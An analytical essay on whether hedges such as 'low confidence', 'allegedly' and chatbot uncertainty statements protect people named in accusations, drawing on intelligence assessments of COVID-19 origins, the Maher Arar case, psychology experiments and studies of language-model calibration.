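The best-known low-confidence judgments concern the origin of COVID-19. They are about a laboratory and a government, not a private person, but journalists and politicians quoted them widely enough to show how people outside the intelligence agencies treat the label.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021) sets out the agencies' disagreement. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint estimates, judged with low confidence that people most likely caught the virus from an infected animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that the first infection most likely came from a laboratory incident. Analysts at three other agencies could not agree, and some of them favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence.

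The agencies that reported low confidence were choosing between two explanations that all the agencies considered plausible, with evidence that did little to distinguish them. None had received clinical samples or full data from the earliest cases. If "low confidence that" meant "probably not", the first group would have been rejecting an animal origin and some of the last group a laboratory origin, the opposite of what they thought.

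The assessment also broke Directive 203's rule against putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, six years after ODNI had adopted it. According to the assessment, most agencies "assess with low confidence that SARS-CoV-2 probably was not genetically engineered". Outsiders can hardly be expected to separate the two scales when the agencies' own writers combine them.

In February 2023, newspapers learned that the Energy Department, one of the agencies that had been undecided, now favoured a laboratory leak. Its report was classified, so the public learned of the judgment through people who had read it. The Wall Street Journal's headline, reproduced in KFF Health News' *Energy Department Shifts Assessment On Covid Origins To ‘Likely’ Lab Leak*, called a leak the "Most Likely Origin" without giving a confidence level. The headline on CNN's report by Herb and Bertrand (2023),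 *US Energy department assesses Covid-19 likely resulted from lab leak*, also omitted the confidence level, although the rest of it mentioned a divide among the agencies. The Journal and CNN both reported the low confidence in the body of their articles.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner was puzzled by the excitement. In *Intelligence is Not the Same Thing as Confidence*, he pointed out that one agency had shifted modestly from "undecided", while the National Intelligence Council and four other agencies still held the opposite view, also with low confidence.

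Dailymotion's headline *US Energy Department's Updated Report Suggests Low Confidence in Natural Origin* applied "low confidence" to the wrong explanation. According to the accompanying text, the department had "low confidence" that the virus "accidentally escaped from a lab". Whoever wrote the headline may have taken "low confidence" in its everyday sense of doubt, and thought that the department could not both favour a leak and doubt it. Moving the doubt to natural origin would remove the apparent contradiction. This is a guess about one headline, but the everyday meaning makes such a mistake easy.

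The CIA changed its position on the origin of COVID in January 2025. Its spokesperson said that the agency "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin is "more likely than a natural origin", and that both "remain plausible". The label can fit in a headline. CBS News included "low confidence" in the second half of one that began *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak*. The headline of FOX 13 News' *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* omitted the label, but the article includes it twice.

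Even the headline that kept the label changed the CIA's stated likelihood. The CIA's "more likely than a natural origin" is true at odds of 51 to 49. The headline's "most likely originated from a lab leak" is accurate if it means a leak is the likeliest explanation, but many people use "most likely" to mean "very likely". The headlines also left out that the CIA still considered both explanations plausible.

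The CIA had reanalysed existing material without any new intelligence, and a memo from the same month confirmed that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural origin, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*. We should expect this of low-confidence judgments, because competent people can read weak evidence differently, and an agency can change its position without learning anything new.

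Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the CIA's conclusion and said, "Now, the most important thing is to make China pay". His statement is some evidence that a label does little to restrain readers who already want to act. It is poor evidence that the label confuses people, because the chairman of that committee knows what low confidence means. A few months later, President Trump's budget request described a lab origin as "now confirmed by several intelligence agencies".

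People without such a stake may never have seen the "low confidence" label. In April 2025, Rasmussen Reports told 1,096 likely voters that the CIA had concluded the virus "probably originated" in a Chinese laboratory, and asked how confident they were that the CIA was right (*Questions*, 2025). The question did not mention the CIA's own level of confidence.

### Whether readers can keep the two apart

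The most encouraging evidence comes from two experiments by Friedman and Zeckhauser. In the first, national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions, and each of the three meanings of confidence affected their evaluations differently. In the second, people with little experience of assessing uncertainty made political forecasts and consistently told the meanings apart. People can therefore learn the distinction. But the experiments set out the three meanings separately, and a reader who sees only "low confidence" in brackets gets less help.

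Experience inside the agencies is less encouraging. According to NIU, senior officials' questions about the reports showed that they were confused when one sentence gave both likelihood and confidence. Their frustration led Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director at ODNI, to call in 2013 for separate statements, which became the 2015 rule. But the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence levels in December 2018, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. NIU's paper considers dropping the labels altogether. It relies on documents and officials' comments rather than a controlled test, but these readers had training and regular practice, and they could question the writers directly.

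Probability and confidence are easy to confuse partly because the same facts affect both. A second independent witness makes a theft more probable and also improves the evidence for it. NIU quotes an analyst who suspected that the agencies were trying "to communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales". In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources. A rating such as "70%, source grade D" would be hard to misread as "probably not", but the agency soon gave up the system.

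Researchers have tested likelihood words more than confidence labels. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, compared the standard terms with lines or shapes of varying thickness and darkness. Analysts were more sensitive to the probability when they saw words rather than thickness, but words did no better than darkness. The results are discouraging for readers outside the agencies. Mandel and Irwin rescored the experiment by Wintle and colleagues more generously and still concluded that the agencies' methods don't align what writers mean with what readers understand. A member of the public who reads "probably (low confidence)" has to interpret both "probably" and "low confidence", and the definition of the second is harder to find.

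None of these experiments tested how the public interprets a bare confidence label beside an accusation against a named person. Researchers could easily test this by showing one group "Farnwick stole (low confidence)" and another "Farnwick probably stole, but the evidence is weak", then asking both groups to estimate the chance that she did it.

Confidence labels can still be useful when readers receive them often, know the definitions and can ask questions. A minister who reads that a judgment is likely but rests on one doubtful source can postpone a decision, order more work or choose a step that is easy to reverse. A label can also protect an accused person by giving the reader a reason to check before acting, especially if it comes with an explanation. An employer knows what to check after reading "low confidence, because the only source concerns someone with the same surname", but not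 after reading only "low confidence".

Experienced readers may need new training when AI has produced part of the analysis. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* reports that British decision-makers trusted such analysis more when non-AI sources corroborated it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly, and participants repeatedly suggested that they would need basic training in AI before relying on it for important decisions.

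### What analysts must supply besides a label

An analyst's confidence label comes with information that lets readers test it. Directive 203 requires analysts to identify their sources and describe what affects their credibility, such as age, access, motive and possible bias. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, says a companion directive requires a numbered reference whenever a judgment or confidence level depends on a source. An AI Overview often has links too, but a link doesn't show whether the source is credible, or even whether it supports the sentence. None of the links under the false claim about a suit against Wolf River Electric supported that claim.

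Analysts must also state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. The false overview about Ashley MacIsaac depended on the assumption that two men with the same surname were one man, which would have looked weak as soon as it was written out. The directive also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives. Doing so might have exposed the same error, since the obvious alternative was that the pages described somebody else.

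When analysts change a major judgment, they must explain how it differs from what they published before. Google's overviews dated the nonexistent lawsuit against Wolf River to 2022 in one search and to March 2024 in another. A customer who saw one version had no way of knowing about the other, although the contradiction was the best available clue that both were false.

The common standards of PHIA (2025) require British analysts to keep a fully referenced copy of each report, including evidence against its main judgments, and to make judgments that evidence could in principle show to be false. A chatbot can list sources and counterarguments when asked, but the list may be as unreliable as the answer. ChatGPT, for example, cited a nonexistent newspaper article to support its false story about a law professor.

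Two other safeguards help protect the people described in intelligence reports. Directive 203 allows analysts to include information that identifies a person only when a specific analytic purpose requires it, and agencies must have procedures for preventing and correcting errors in that information. Secrecy rules also restrict who may read many reports. The Energy Department's report on COVID-19 went to the White House and key members of Congress before someone described it to the press. A public chatbot will usually answer anyone who types a name, whatever the reason. Secrecy rules would make no sense for a search engine, and they exist mainly to protect secrets, but they also keep weak judgments about individuals among readers with some training in using them.

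The standards don't guarantee good analysis, and the former analyst in the Cipher Brief doubts that his colleagues often used the official scale. But the standards give readers several ways to find out that a judgment is weak, while a chatbot answer that adopts only the words "low confidence" gives them one.

### Maher Arar

In one Canadian case, officials passed on a damaging description of a named man without such safeguards. Maher Arar, a telecommunications engineer with Canadian and Syrian citizenship, came to the attention of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in October 2001 because he had met a man it was investigating. He was a person of interest, meaning someone who might have useful information. But when the RCMP asked American customs officials to watch for him and his wife, it falsely described the couple as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda.

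That description hedged the links to al-Qaeda with "suspected" but stated "extremists" as fact. In 2006, the commission of inquiry led by the judge Dennis O'Connor found that the RCMP had no basis for the description. It also found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or threatened Canada's security.

RCMP policy required officers to check information for relevance and reliability before sharing it, and to attach caveats, which here are written conditions on how the recipient may use a document and who they may pass it to. The investigators instead gave the American agencies their whole database on the case without checking it or attaching caveats.

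American officials arrested Arar in September 2002 while he was changing planes in New York, and sent him to Syria. He spent almost a year in prison there, and his jailers tortured him. The American government declined to take part in the inquiry, so O'Connor could not establish exactly why it had acted. He concluded that it had very likely relied on information from the RCMP. In January 2007, Canada's prime minister apologised to Arar, and the government paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars plus his legal costs.

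The American officials who read the description of Arar had the power to deport people, which chatbots and concert organisers lack. But they were trained professionals, for whom the case for labels is strongest, and their Canadian colleagues had not checked the description before sending it. A more careful hedge might have changed little. Caveats, by contrast, would have required the Americans to ask the RCMP before using the material for another purpose, which would have given someone in Canada a chance to notice that the description had no basis.

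## "Allegedly" and the reader's view of the accused

The attribution hedge "allegedly" marks a claim as someone's accusation without indicating how likely it is to be true or how strong the evidence is. "Odile Farnwick allegedly stole from the rowing club" is equally correct whether her accuser is the club's auditor or a neighbour who dislikes her.

How much an accusation should raise a reader's suspicion depends on how much more likely it is to be made against a guilty person than an innocent one. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 club treasurers, or 1%, steal. If somebody accuses 40% of the thieves and 2% of the honest treasurers, an accusation is 20 times more likely against a thief. But 198 honest treasurers are accused and only 40 thieves, so a reader who knows only that a treasurer has been accused should put the chance of theft at 40 in 238, or about 17%.

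The same arithmetic gives very different answers for other accusers. The ratios below are invented, but each row fits the word "allegedly".

| Accuser | How much likelier the accusation is if she stole | Chance that she stole |
|---|---|---|
| A rival who accuses many people | 2 times | 2% |
| A member who has seen some of the accounts | 20 times | 17% |
| An auditor who has checked all the accounts | 200 times | 67% |
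| Nobody, because a language model invented the accuser | no likelier | 1% |

A second accuser can raise the figure a great deal. If two members with a ratio of 20 accuse Farnwick independently, the chance rises from 1% to about 80%. People seem to reason roughly this way. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of research on gossip, describes evidence that they give more credit to gossip from several independent sources. Online, it is hard to know which sources are independent. A customer who read both Google's false overview about Wolf River Electric and the Reddit comment that seems to have come from it would have counted two accusers, although there were none.

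### The invented accuser

When nobody has made the accusation, "allegedly" is itself false, as the hedges in the Wolf River overview were, and careful reading doesn't help. In the example above, a reader who reasons perfectly from "Farnwick allegedly stole" puts the chance of theft at 17%. The right figure is still 1%, because the model would have written the same sentence about an honest treasurer. Readers can avoid this error only by finding out whether anyone made the accusation.

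A reader who can't check whether the accuser is real could allow for the chance that the system invented one. If half the accusers a system mentions are real and the rest are invented regardless of guilt, the right figure is halfway between 17% and 1%, or about 9%. If 95% are real, it is about 16%. But few readers could know the share of real accusers for the system they are using, and it probably differs between a senator, whom reporters write about daily, and a solar installer.

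In ordinary conversation, people rarely have reason to doubt that an accuser exists. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, proposed that people who overhear a leading question infer that the questioner had evidence for asking it. Someone who asks Farnwick when she started taking the money, for example, presumably has a reason to think she took it. "Allegedly" invites a similar inference because people seldom report an accusation that nobody has made, but a language model can write the word when there was no accusation.

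A headline can damage someone's reputation even if it only asks a question. In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Wegner and colleagues (1981) gave people headlines that stated something incriminating about a person, asked whether it was true, denied it, or reported something neutral. The questions left nearly as bad an impression as the statements. The denials did less damage, but readers still thought worse of the people in them than of those in neutral headlines. Asking whether somebody is linked to a crime asserts even less than "allegedly" does, so a writer can avoid asserting a claim and still harm the person it is about. Google's autocomplete suggestion of a Wolf River lawsuit may have affected readers in the same way.

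Hints can also be harder to correct than explicit claims. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes an experiment in which some people read outright that a man was a suspect, while others read an account that only implied his guilt. A later correction helped both groups but helped the first more, possibly because it contradicted a sentence they remembered, while the second group had inferred his guilt and had no such sentence to discard. If so, an explicit "allegedly" is at least better than a suggestive question, because a later correction can contradict the accusation directly.

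### "Somebody told me"

Hearsay wording can make people believe a statement less. In *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, Mahr and Csibra (2021) gave 427 people short stories in which two speakers contradicted each other. In one, two brothers report different scores for a basketball game that the reader has missed. Each speaker either stated the result plainly or began with "I saw that" or "Somebody told me that".

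People rated how much they believed each speaker on a scale from 1 to 6. The speaker who cited hearsay scored about 1.7 points lower than the one who stated the claim plainly. When the researchers then revealed that both speakers were wrong, people assigned about 1.5 points less blame to the speaker who had cited hearsay for misleading the reader.

Mahr and Csibra explain both effects by what a speaker takes responsibility for. "The Lakers won" commits the speaker to the result, while "Somebody told me that the Lakers won" may commit the speaker only to having heard it. Listeners treat the smaller commitment as a sign that the speaker is unwilling to risk much on the claim. "Allegedly" may therefore both report an accusation and signal that the writer is reluctant to vouch for it. This signal is less informative from a chatbot, which may have picked up the word from its training data and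 has no reputation of its own to risk.

The drop in belief is probably larger than "allegedly" would cause in an ordinary answer. The two speakers could not both be right, so anyone who believed the plain statement had to disbelieve the hearsay. A person who looks up a fiddler's name usually sees only one account. The stories were also about everyday events such as a basketball score, and readers may treat a serious accusation differently.

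Outside the laboratory, people seem to accept most hearsay. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, a field study, found that people overwhelmingly believed the gossip they received. They were slightly less likely to believe it when the gossiper and the target had conflicting interests, which is a sensible reason for doubt. The researchers did not know how much of the gossip was true, so people may have been partly justified in believing it.

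### Hedged gossip about strangers

A reader's dislike can matter as much to the accused as the reader's belief in the accusation. The most direct test of how "allegedly" affects dislike is a Berlin study, *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence* (Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues, 2018). Researchers showed 32 people photographs of 64 strangers while a recording attributed an act to each stranger. For half the faces, the act was neutral, such as showing a customer a new collection. For a quarter, it was bad and stated as fact, as in "He bullied his apprentice". For the remaining quarter, it was equally bad but hedged with a phrase such as "allegedly", "supposedly" or "people say". The researchers rotated the faces among the conditions so that no group looked nastier than another, and included some famous people to make the strangers seem real.

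Participants heard each sentence six times. After a 15-minute break they saw the faces alone, rated how likeable each person was on a five-point scale, and pressed a button to judge each one "negative" or "neutral" based on what they had learned. They repeated the button task six times while electrodes recorded their brain activity.

A second experiment tested whether people ignore hedges only when the news is bad, as a precaution against dangerous strangers. It involved 24 participants and 24 strangers, and added good deeds, some of them hedged ("She is believed to have resuscitated a tourist").

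| What participants had heard | Judged negative, first experiment | Likeability, first experiment | Judged negative, second experiment | Likeability, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad act, stated as fact | 95% | 1.82 | 92% | 2.16 |
| Bad act, hedged | 93% | 1.84 | 92% | 2.16 |
| Neutral act | 7% | 3.38 | 4% | 3.29 |

The hedge made no detectable difference to either measure. Before hearing anything, participants had rated all the groups of faces at about 3. They also did not take noticeably longer to judge the hedged cases. In the first experiment, they took an average of 785 milliseconds to judge people they had heard gossip about, 777 for people they had heard facts about, and 831 for the neutral ones.

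Hedging also made little difference when the reported behavior was good. Participants judged people positively in 83% of trials after a stated good deed and 78% after a hedged one, and rated their likeability at 3.79 and 3.68, respectively. Neither difference was statistically reliable. Readers have no need to protect themselves from someone who may have done a good deed, such as saving a tourist, so caution about danger can't fully explain why the hedges failed.

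The researchers had expected the hedges to affect the late positive potential, a change in voltage recorded at the back of the head about 400 to 600 milliseconds after a face appears. It is larger when people see something with emotional meaning, but earlier studies had found that context, such as learning that an unpleasant scene is fictitious, can reduce it. In both experiments the response was larger for people linked to a bad act than for neutral ones, and about equally large whether or not the act was hedged. The researchers had also expected an earlier brain response to reflect emotion regardless of the hedge, but the bad acts had no reliable effect on it. The recordings agree with the ratings, but they are weak additional evidence because they came from the same few people doing the same task.

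People still trusted the hedged sentences less than the stated facts. A separate group of 38 people rated the sentences from the first experiment for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 11, giving the stated facts an average of 6.65 and the hedged versions 5.70. In the second experiment, the participants themselves did the rating, and sentences about bad acts averaged 7.70 when stated as fact and 6.45 when hedged. Baum and colleagues conclude that people understood the hedges but did not use them when judging the person.

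### How far the Berlin result goes

The main weakness of this conclusion is that the hedges barely lowered trust. In the first experiment, trust fell by less than one point on an 11-point scale, and participants did not trust the "facts" very much to begin with. A small change in trust should produce only a small change in liking, and 32 people might be too few to detect it. The researchers had chosen their sample sizes to detect the difference between emotional and neutral information, which is much larger.

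A rough calculation shows how small the expected change is. In the first experiment, stated bad acts lowered likeability by 1.56 points compared with neutral ones. Hedged sentences received 83% as much trust as stated ones, measured from the bottom of the scale. If dislike had shrunk in the same proportion, the people described in hedged gossip would have scored about 2.08 for likeability. They scored 1.84, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of averages compatible with the data) of 1.69 to 1.98. This is weak evidence against even this modest effect. In the second experiment, the same reasoning predicts 2.37, which is inside the interval of 1.91 to 2.40. That result is consistent both with hedging having no effect and with it reducing dislike by as much as the trust ratings imply. Neither scale measures probability, so the calculation is only a guide.

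Baum and colleagues responded to the objection with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Factors of 42 and 47 are strong evidence that people trusted gossip less than facts, but they don't address the objection that the difference was small. For judgments of people linked to bad acts, the factor in the first experiment was 1.3, which the researchers call inconclusive. In the second, it favoured no difference by 4.6 to 1, which is moderate evidence.

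The button task also left little room for nuance. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that a stranger bullied an apprentice, and must choose between "negative" and "neutral", may reasonably press "negative" every time. The instruction to judge people by what they had learned could also have turned the task into a test of whether participants remembered what kind of act went with each face. The likeability ratings are better evidence because they allow finer distinctions and because participants gave them spontaneously, which largely avoids the memory problem.

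Hearing each sentence six times is different from reading an AI answer once. The repetition may have linked the face to the act more strongly than to the word "allegedly". Some of the acts, including the killing of a child, were also so extreme that even slight suspicion might produce strong dislike.

The researchers left out hedged neutral sentences because ones like "He allegedly consulted a technician" sound ironic. That is a good reason, but the irony also suggests that "allegedly" may make even a harmless act seem shady. If so, the word could cast doubt on an accusation and suspicion on the person, and the two effects could cancel out and look like no effect. With good deeds, doubt and suspicion should both make the person less likeable. The hedged good deeds did score slightly lower than the stated ones, but the gap was too small to support this explanation.

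These experiments therefore give reason to doubt that "allegedly" protects people much from dislike. They don't establish that the word has no effect, and they can't show why it failed. Participants may have ignored the hedge when they heard it or forgotten it by the time they saw the face again.

### Newspapers that readers distrust

*Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility* (Baum and Abdel Rahman, 2020) used a much stronger signal of unreliability, replacing the hedges with the logos and layouts of eight well-known German news outlets. In a preliminary survey, people had rated four of the outlets as credible (averaging 1.77 on a scale from −3 to 3) and four as not credible (−1.64). Thirty new participants read each invented headline about a stranger five times, on what looked like one of these outlets' websites, and later judged the strangers'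 faces on a five-point scale.

People in negative headlines were rated about 1.5 points less likeable than people in neutral ones, and the outlet made no reliable difference to that gap or to the later judgments. Participants knew which outlets they distrusted, since they rated the two groups of outlets about three points apart on a five-point trust scale. The researchers also addressed the objection that the judgments in the earlier experiments might have become habitual because each participant judged every face 20 times. The first judgments alone showed the same pattern.

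People had noticed the logos. In a separate eye-tracking test, 12 people looked at the logo for about 0.9 seconds per page. The late brain response to people in negative headlines was about a quarter smaller when the outlet was distrusted. The researchers had predicted a smaller response, but with 30 participants the difference could easily be chance.

However, nobody asked the participants whether they believed the individual headlines. Someone can distrust a tabloid in general and still assume that it would not invent a named person's arrest. In interviews afterwards, 27 of 29 participants expressed no doubt that the reports were authentic. If they believed the headlines in both kinds of outlet, that could explain why they disliked the people in both.

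In much the same way, a user may agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe a particular answer. General distrust of chatbots would then do little to protect the person the answer accuses.

### The "disputed" tag

Eggleston, Cook and Over (2022), in *The influence of fake news on face-trait learning*, did ask readers whether they believed each claim. In two experiments, each with 128 people, participants saw invented tweets that paired a computer-generated face with a headline about something good or bad the person had done. Half the tweets had a tag, similar to one Twitter used at the time, marking the story as disputed. Participants saw each tweet twice and rated how believable it was from −50 to +50. Later they saw the faces alone and rated each person's trustworthiness on a similar scale.

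In the first experiment, the tag made tweets less believable, lowering their average believability score from 18 to −8. It also protected the people pictured, as long as readers judged them immediately. Without the tag, people in good headlines scored 14.4 for trustworthiness and people in bad ones scored 10.6. With it, the scores were 13.3 and 12.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, participants spent ten minutes between the two stages thinking of uses for objects such as a brick and a paperclip. People in good headlines still scored higher than people in bad ones (9.8 versus 8.6), but the tag no longer made any detectable difference, even though participants had again found the tagged tweets much less believable when they read them.

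This is the clearest evidence that belief and impression can differ, but the delayed result is less certain than it looks. After ten minutes, the headlines themselves changed trustworthiness ratings by only 1.2 points on a 101-point scale. Even if the tag had halved that effect, the difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers also did not test the difference between the two experiments, so the evidence that the delay caused the change is indirect.

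In each experiment, 42 people, about a quarter of those tested, said they had not noticed the tag, although it was on half the tweets and their task was to rate how believable each tweet was. The researchers replaced them, so the published results describe only readers who noticed the tag. The share who miss a tag is probably higher among people scrolling through their phones.

"Disputed" is also a stronger hedge than "allegedly", because it means that somebody contests the claim. If it protects people for only a few minutes, there is little reason to expect more from "allegedly", which means only that somebody made the claim. Even brief protection may matter, since a customer who reads an overview while choosing between two installers may decide within those few minutes. Eggleston and colleagues also cite research in which people whose faces looked trustworthy received more lenient criminal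 sentences, so a small change in impression could have consequences in some cases.

### Evidence that believability matters

Other psychologists have found that impressions do depend on belief. In *Believability of evidence matters for correcting social impressions*, Cone, Flaharty and Ferguson (2019) studied implicit impressions, the quick reactions to a person that researchers infer from indirect tasks instead of asking. Across seven studies, people changed their implicit impression of someone more when they found the new evidence about that person more believable, even after the researchers accounted for how extreme the evidence was. Many psychologists had thought that such reactions did not depend on whether information was true.

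The review *When and How Implicit First Impressions Can Be Updated* concludes that implicit impressions respond to information that is believable, reveals a lot about the person's character, or gives earlier experience a new meaning. *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People* reports that revealing and believable evidence can change them very quickly. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in two of three experiments that readers can also discount an accusation that someone has clearly withdrawn.

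These findings contradict the Berlin results less directly than they first seem to. Cone and colleagues related people's impressions to how believable each of them found the evidence, while Baum and colleagues changed a word and compared averages. If "allegedly" hardly alters how believable people find an accusation, impressions can depend heavily on belief and still not change when the word is added. On this view, a hedge that created real doubt would protect the accused.

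The first experiment by Eggleston and colleagues supports this reading. Their tag lowered believability by about 26 points on a 101-point scale, compared with about one point in ten for the Berlin hedges, and it briefly improved readers' impression of the accused. The results for the German news outlets are harder to reconcile with this reading, because participants strongly distrusted half of the outlets and it made no difference. They fit only if participants believed the headlines regardless of the outlet, which is plausible, but nobody measured it.

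### What could reconcile the results

Differences in timing may explain part of the conflict. Eggleston and colleagues had participants consider whether each tweet was believable as they read it, whereas the Berlin participants answered questions such as whether the behaviour was common. People who assess whether a claim is true may connect the doubt with the person more firmly. The doubt may then fade sooner than the impression. *Source memory for advertisements* found a similar pattern with products. Labelling a statement as advertising lowered its credibility strongly at first but much less at a later test.

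The seriousness of the accusation may explain more. In *Impression formation stimuli*, 400 people rated 160 descriptions of behaviour. They found more extreme acts, whether good or bad, less believable but more informative about the person. The paper connects this with research on misinformation that people find "informative if true", meaning that they doubt the claim but are still influenced by it because it would matter so much if it were right.

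Suppose a reader's dislike of an accused person equals the probability the reader assigns to the accusation multiplied by how bad the act is, up to a maximum of 10. Let rudeness to a waiter count as 2 and child abuse as 100. If a hedge lowers the probability from 60% to 50%, dislike of the person accused of rudeness falls from 1.2 to 1.0, but dislike of the person accused of abuse stays at 10, because 60 and 50 both exceed the maximum. A hedge would reduce dislike of the person accused of abuse only if it brought the probability below 10%.

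This model is consistent with both sets of results. Impressions depend on belief, as Cone and colleagues found, but a word that shifts belief slightly does not change them when the alleged act is bad enough. Baum and colleagues suggest that hedges might work differently with less extreme behaviour. A direct test would use accusations of varying gravity, show each one once, and ask every reader how likely it is to be true and how likeable the person seems. It should also include chatbot answers, which readers may trust more or less than the recorded sentences, newspaper pages, headlines and tweets used in the experiments described here.

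If the model is roughly right, "allegedly" protects people least against the accusations that can ruin them. The overview that falsely called Ashley MacIsaac a convicted sex offender would still have been false with "allegedly" added, because nobody had accused him. A council worried about its community's safety might well have cancelled the concert anyway. The word protects someone accused of late deliveries or a rude email more, because readers risk less by ignoring the claim.

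In the experiment by Mahr and Csibra, citing hearsay reduced the blame on a mistaken speaker by nearly as much as it reduced belief in the statement. The Berlin results suggest that dislike of the accused changes less than either. If so, "allegedly" does more for the reputation of whoever publishes an accusation than for the person it names. Courts are less forgiving than readers and often hold people responsible for accusations they repeat.

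## When a chatbot says it is unsure

A chatbot can express its own uncertainty by writing "I'm not sure, but it seems that Odile Farnwick stole from the rowing club." This wording warns readers that the chatbot may be wrong, whereas "allegedly" attributes the claim to an accuser. The warning helps Farnwick only if the chatbot hedges false claims more often than true ones and users become more careful when they see the hedge.

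### Stated certainty and accuracy

A system is calibrated if its stated certainty matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% certainty should be correct. To test this, researchers ask a model for an answer and a certainty rating from 0 to 100, group the answers by rating, and count how many in each group are right.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented financial documents. The table gives the results for two of the models when the folder also contained irrelevant documents.

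| Model | Stated certainty | Answers | Average stated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0–59 | 6 | 43% | 17% |
| | 60–79 | 5 | 72% | 100% |
| | 80–89 | 26 | 85% | 65% |
| | 90–100 | 81 | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 60–79 | 2 | 75% | 0% |
| | 80–89 | 3 | 86% | 33% |
| | 90–100 | 118 | 98% | 81% |

Fable 5 was a little overconfident, but its confidence scores gave some indication of which answers were right, since most answers scored below 60 were wrong and most scored above 90 were right. GPT-5.6 Sol put 118 of its 123 answers in the top confidence group, and about a fifth of those were wrong. A user who saw "98%" beside nearly every answer could not have used the scores to tell which ones were wrong.

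The smallest groups in the table are too small to support firm conclusions. The grading program also marked some correct answers wrong because they gave a date or company name in an unexpected form, so both models were probably more accurate than the table shows. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated certainty of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that to about 50%.

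Other models differ even more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored each stated probability by the square of its distance from the outcome. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% each time averages 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models scored worse than the guessing average, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367.

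A quarter of those questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The better models usually gave about 25% confidence for them. This is encouraging because models often have no better basis for answering whether a private person once stole something. But the test required models to give a number with every answer, and people who look up a name rarely ask for one.

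### Why hedges miss false claims

Calibration alone doesn't protect anyone from a false accusation. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 60% confidence in every answer and was right 60% of the time. Its users still couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

A falsely accused person needs the model to be less certain of false claims than of true ones. Researchers call this discrimination and measure it by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher certainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that always ranks the right answer higher scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5. Yona and colleagues report that published scores for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. For biographies written by GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller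 model, the scores were 0.68 to 0.72.

Suppose a model with a score of 0.70 makes 1,000 claims about people, 50 of them false, and hedges the claims it is least certain of. If its certainty about true and false claims follows two bell curves of equal width, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Claims hedged | False claims hedged | False claims stated flatly | Chance that a hedged claim is false |
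|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 36 | 14% |
| 400 | 34 | 16 | 8% |
| 715 | 45 | 5 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 5% |

A model that hedges sparingly states most of its false claims without a hedge. Its hedges elsewhere may even make those claims more credible, because a reader who has seen the system express doubt can assume it had no doubt about the claims it didn't hedge. A model that hedges enough to cover nearly all the false claims also hedges most of the true ones. A reader would then have to check about 16 hedged claims to find each error, and could reasonably stop checking. A general disclaimer works like the bottom row, since it covers every claim equally.

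Both problems shrink when a model is better at telling false claims from true ones. With a discrimination score of 0.90, the same model could hedge 45 of the 50 false claims while hedging about 330 claims in total, instead of 715.

A model could also withhold its doubtful answers, but in a simulation by Yona and colleagues with a score of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The researchers therefore recommend that models hedge doubtful answers instead, and argue that a properly hedged error is only "a hypothesis offered for consideration". This is sensible for a doubtful date for a television series, but much less attractive for a crime, because the hypothesis that Farnwick is a thief can harm her while people consider it.

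### Whether the words match the model's own certainty

Yona and colleagues propose the more modest goal of matching a model's wording to its internal certainty. A model would hedge when it would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Its hedging would depend on how stable the answer was, not on whether it was true. They judge that current models are far from this goal. Even a model that met it would state some false accusations without hedging, because a model that confuses the same two men every time gives a stable answer.

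*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether models at least use their own hedges consistently. Liu and Cohan gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 sets of questions and told them to hedge when uncertain. To estimate how certain a model was of a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged the results for each hedging phrase.

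Within one set of questions, a phrase's average certainty predicted the model's certainty to within 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different set, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. A user who has learned how much certainty "probably" signals in GPT-5's answers about science may therefore misjudge the same word in an answer about a person.

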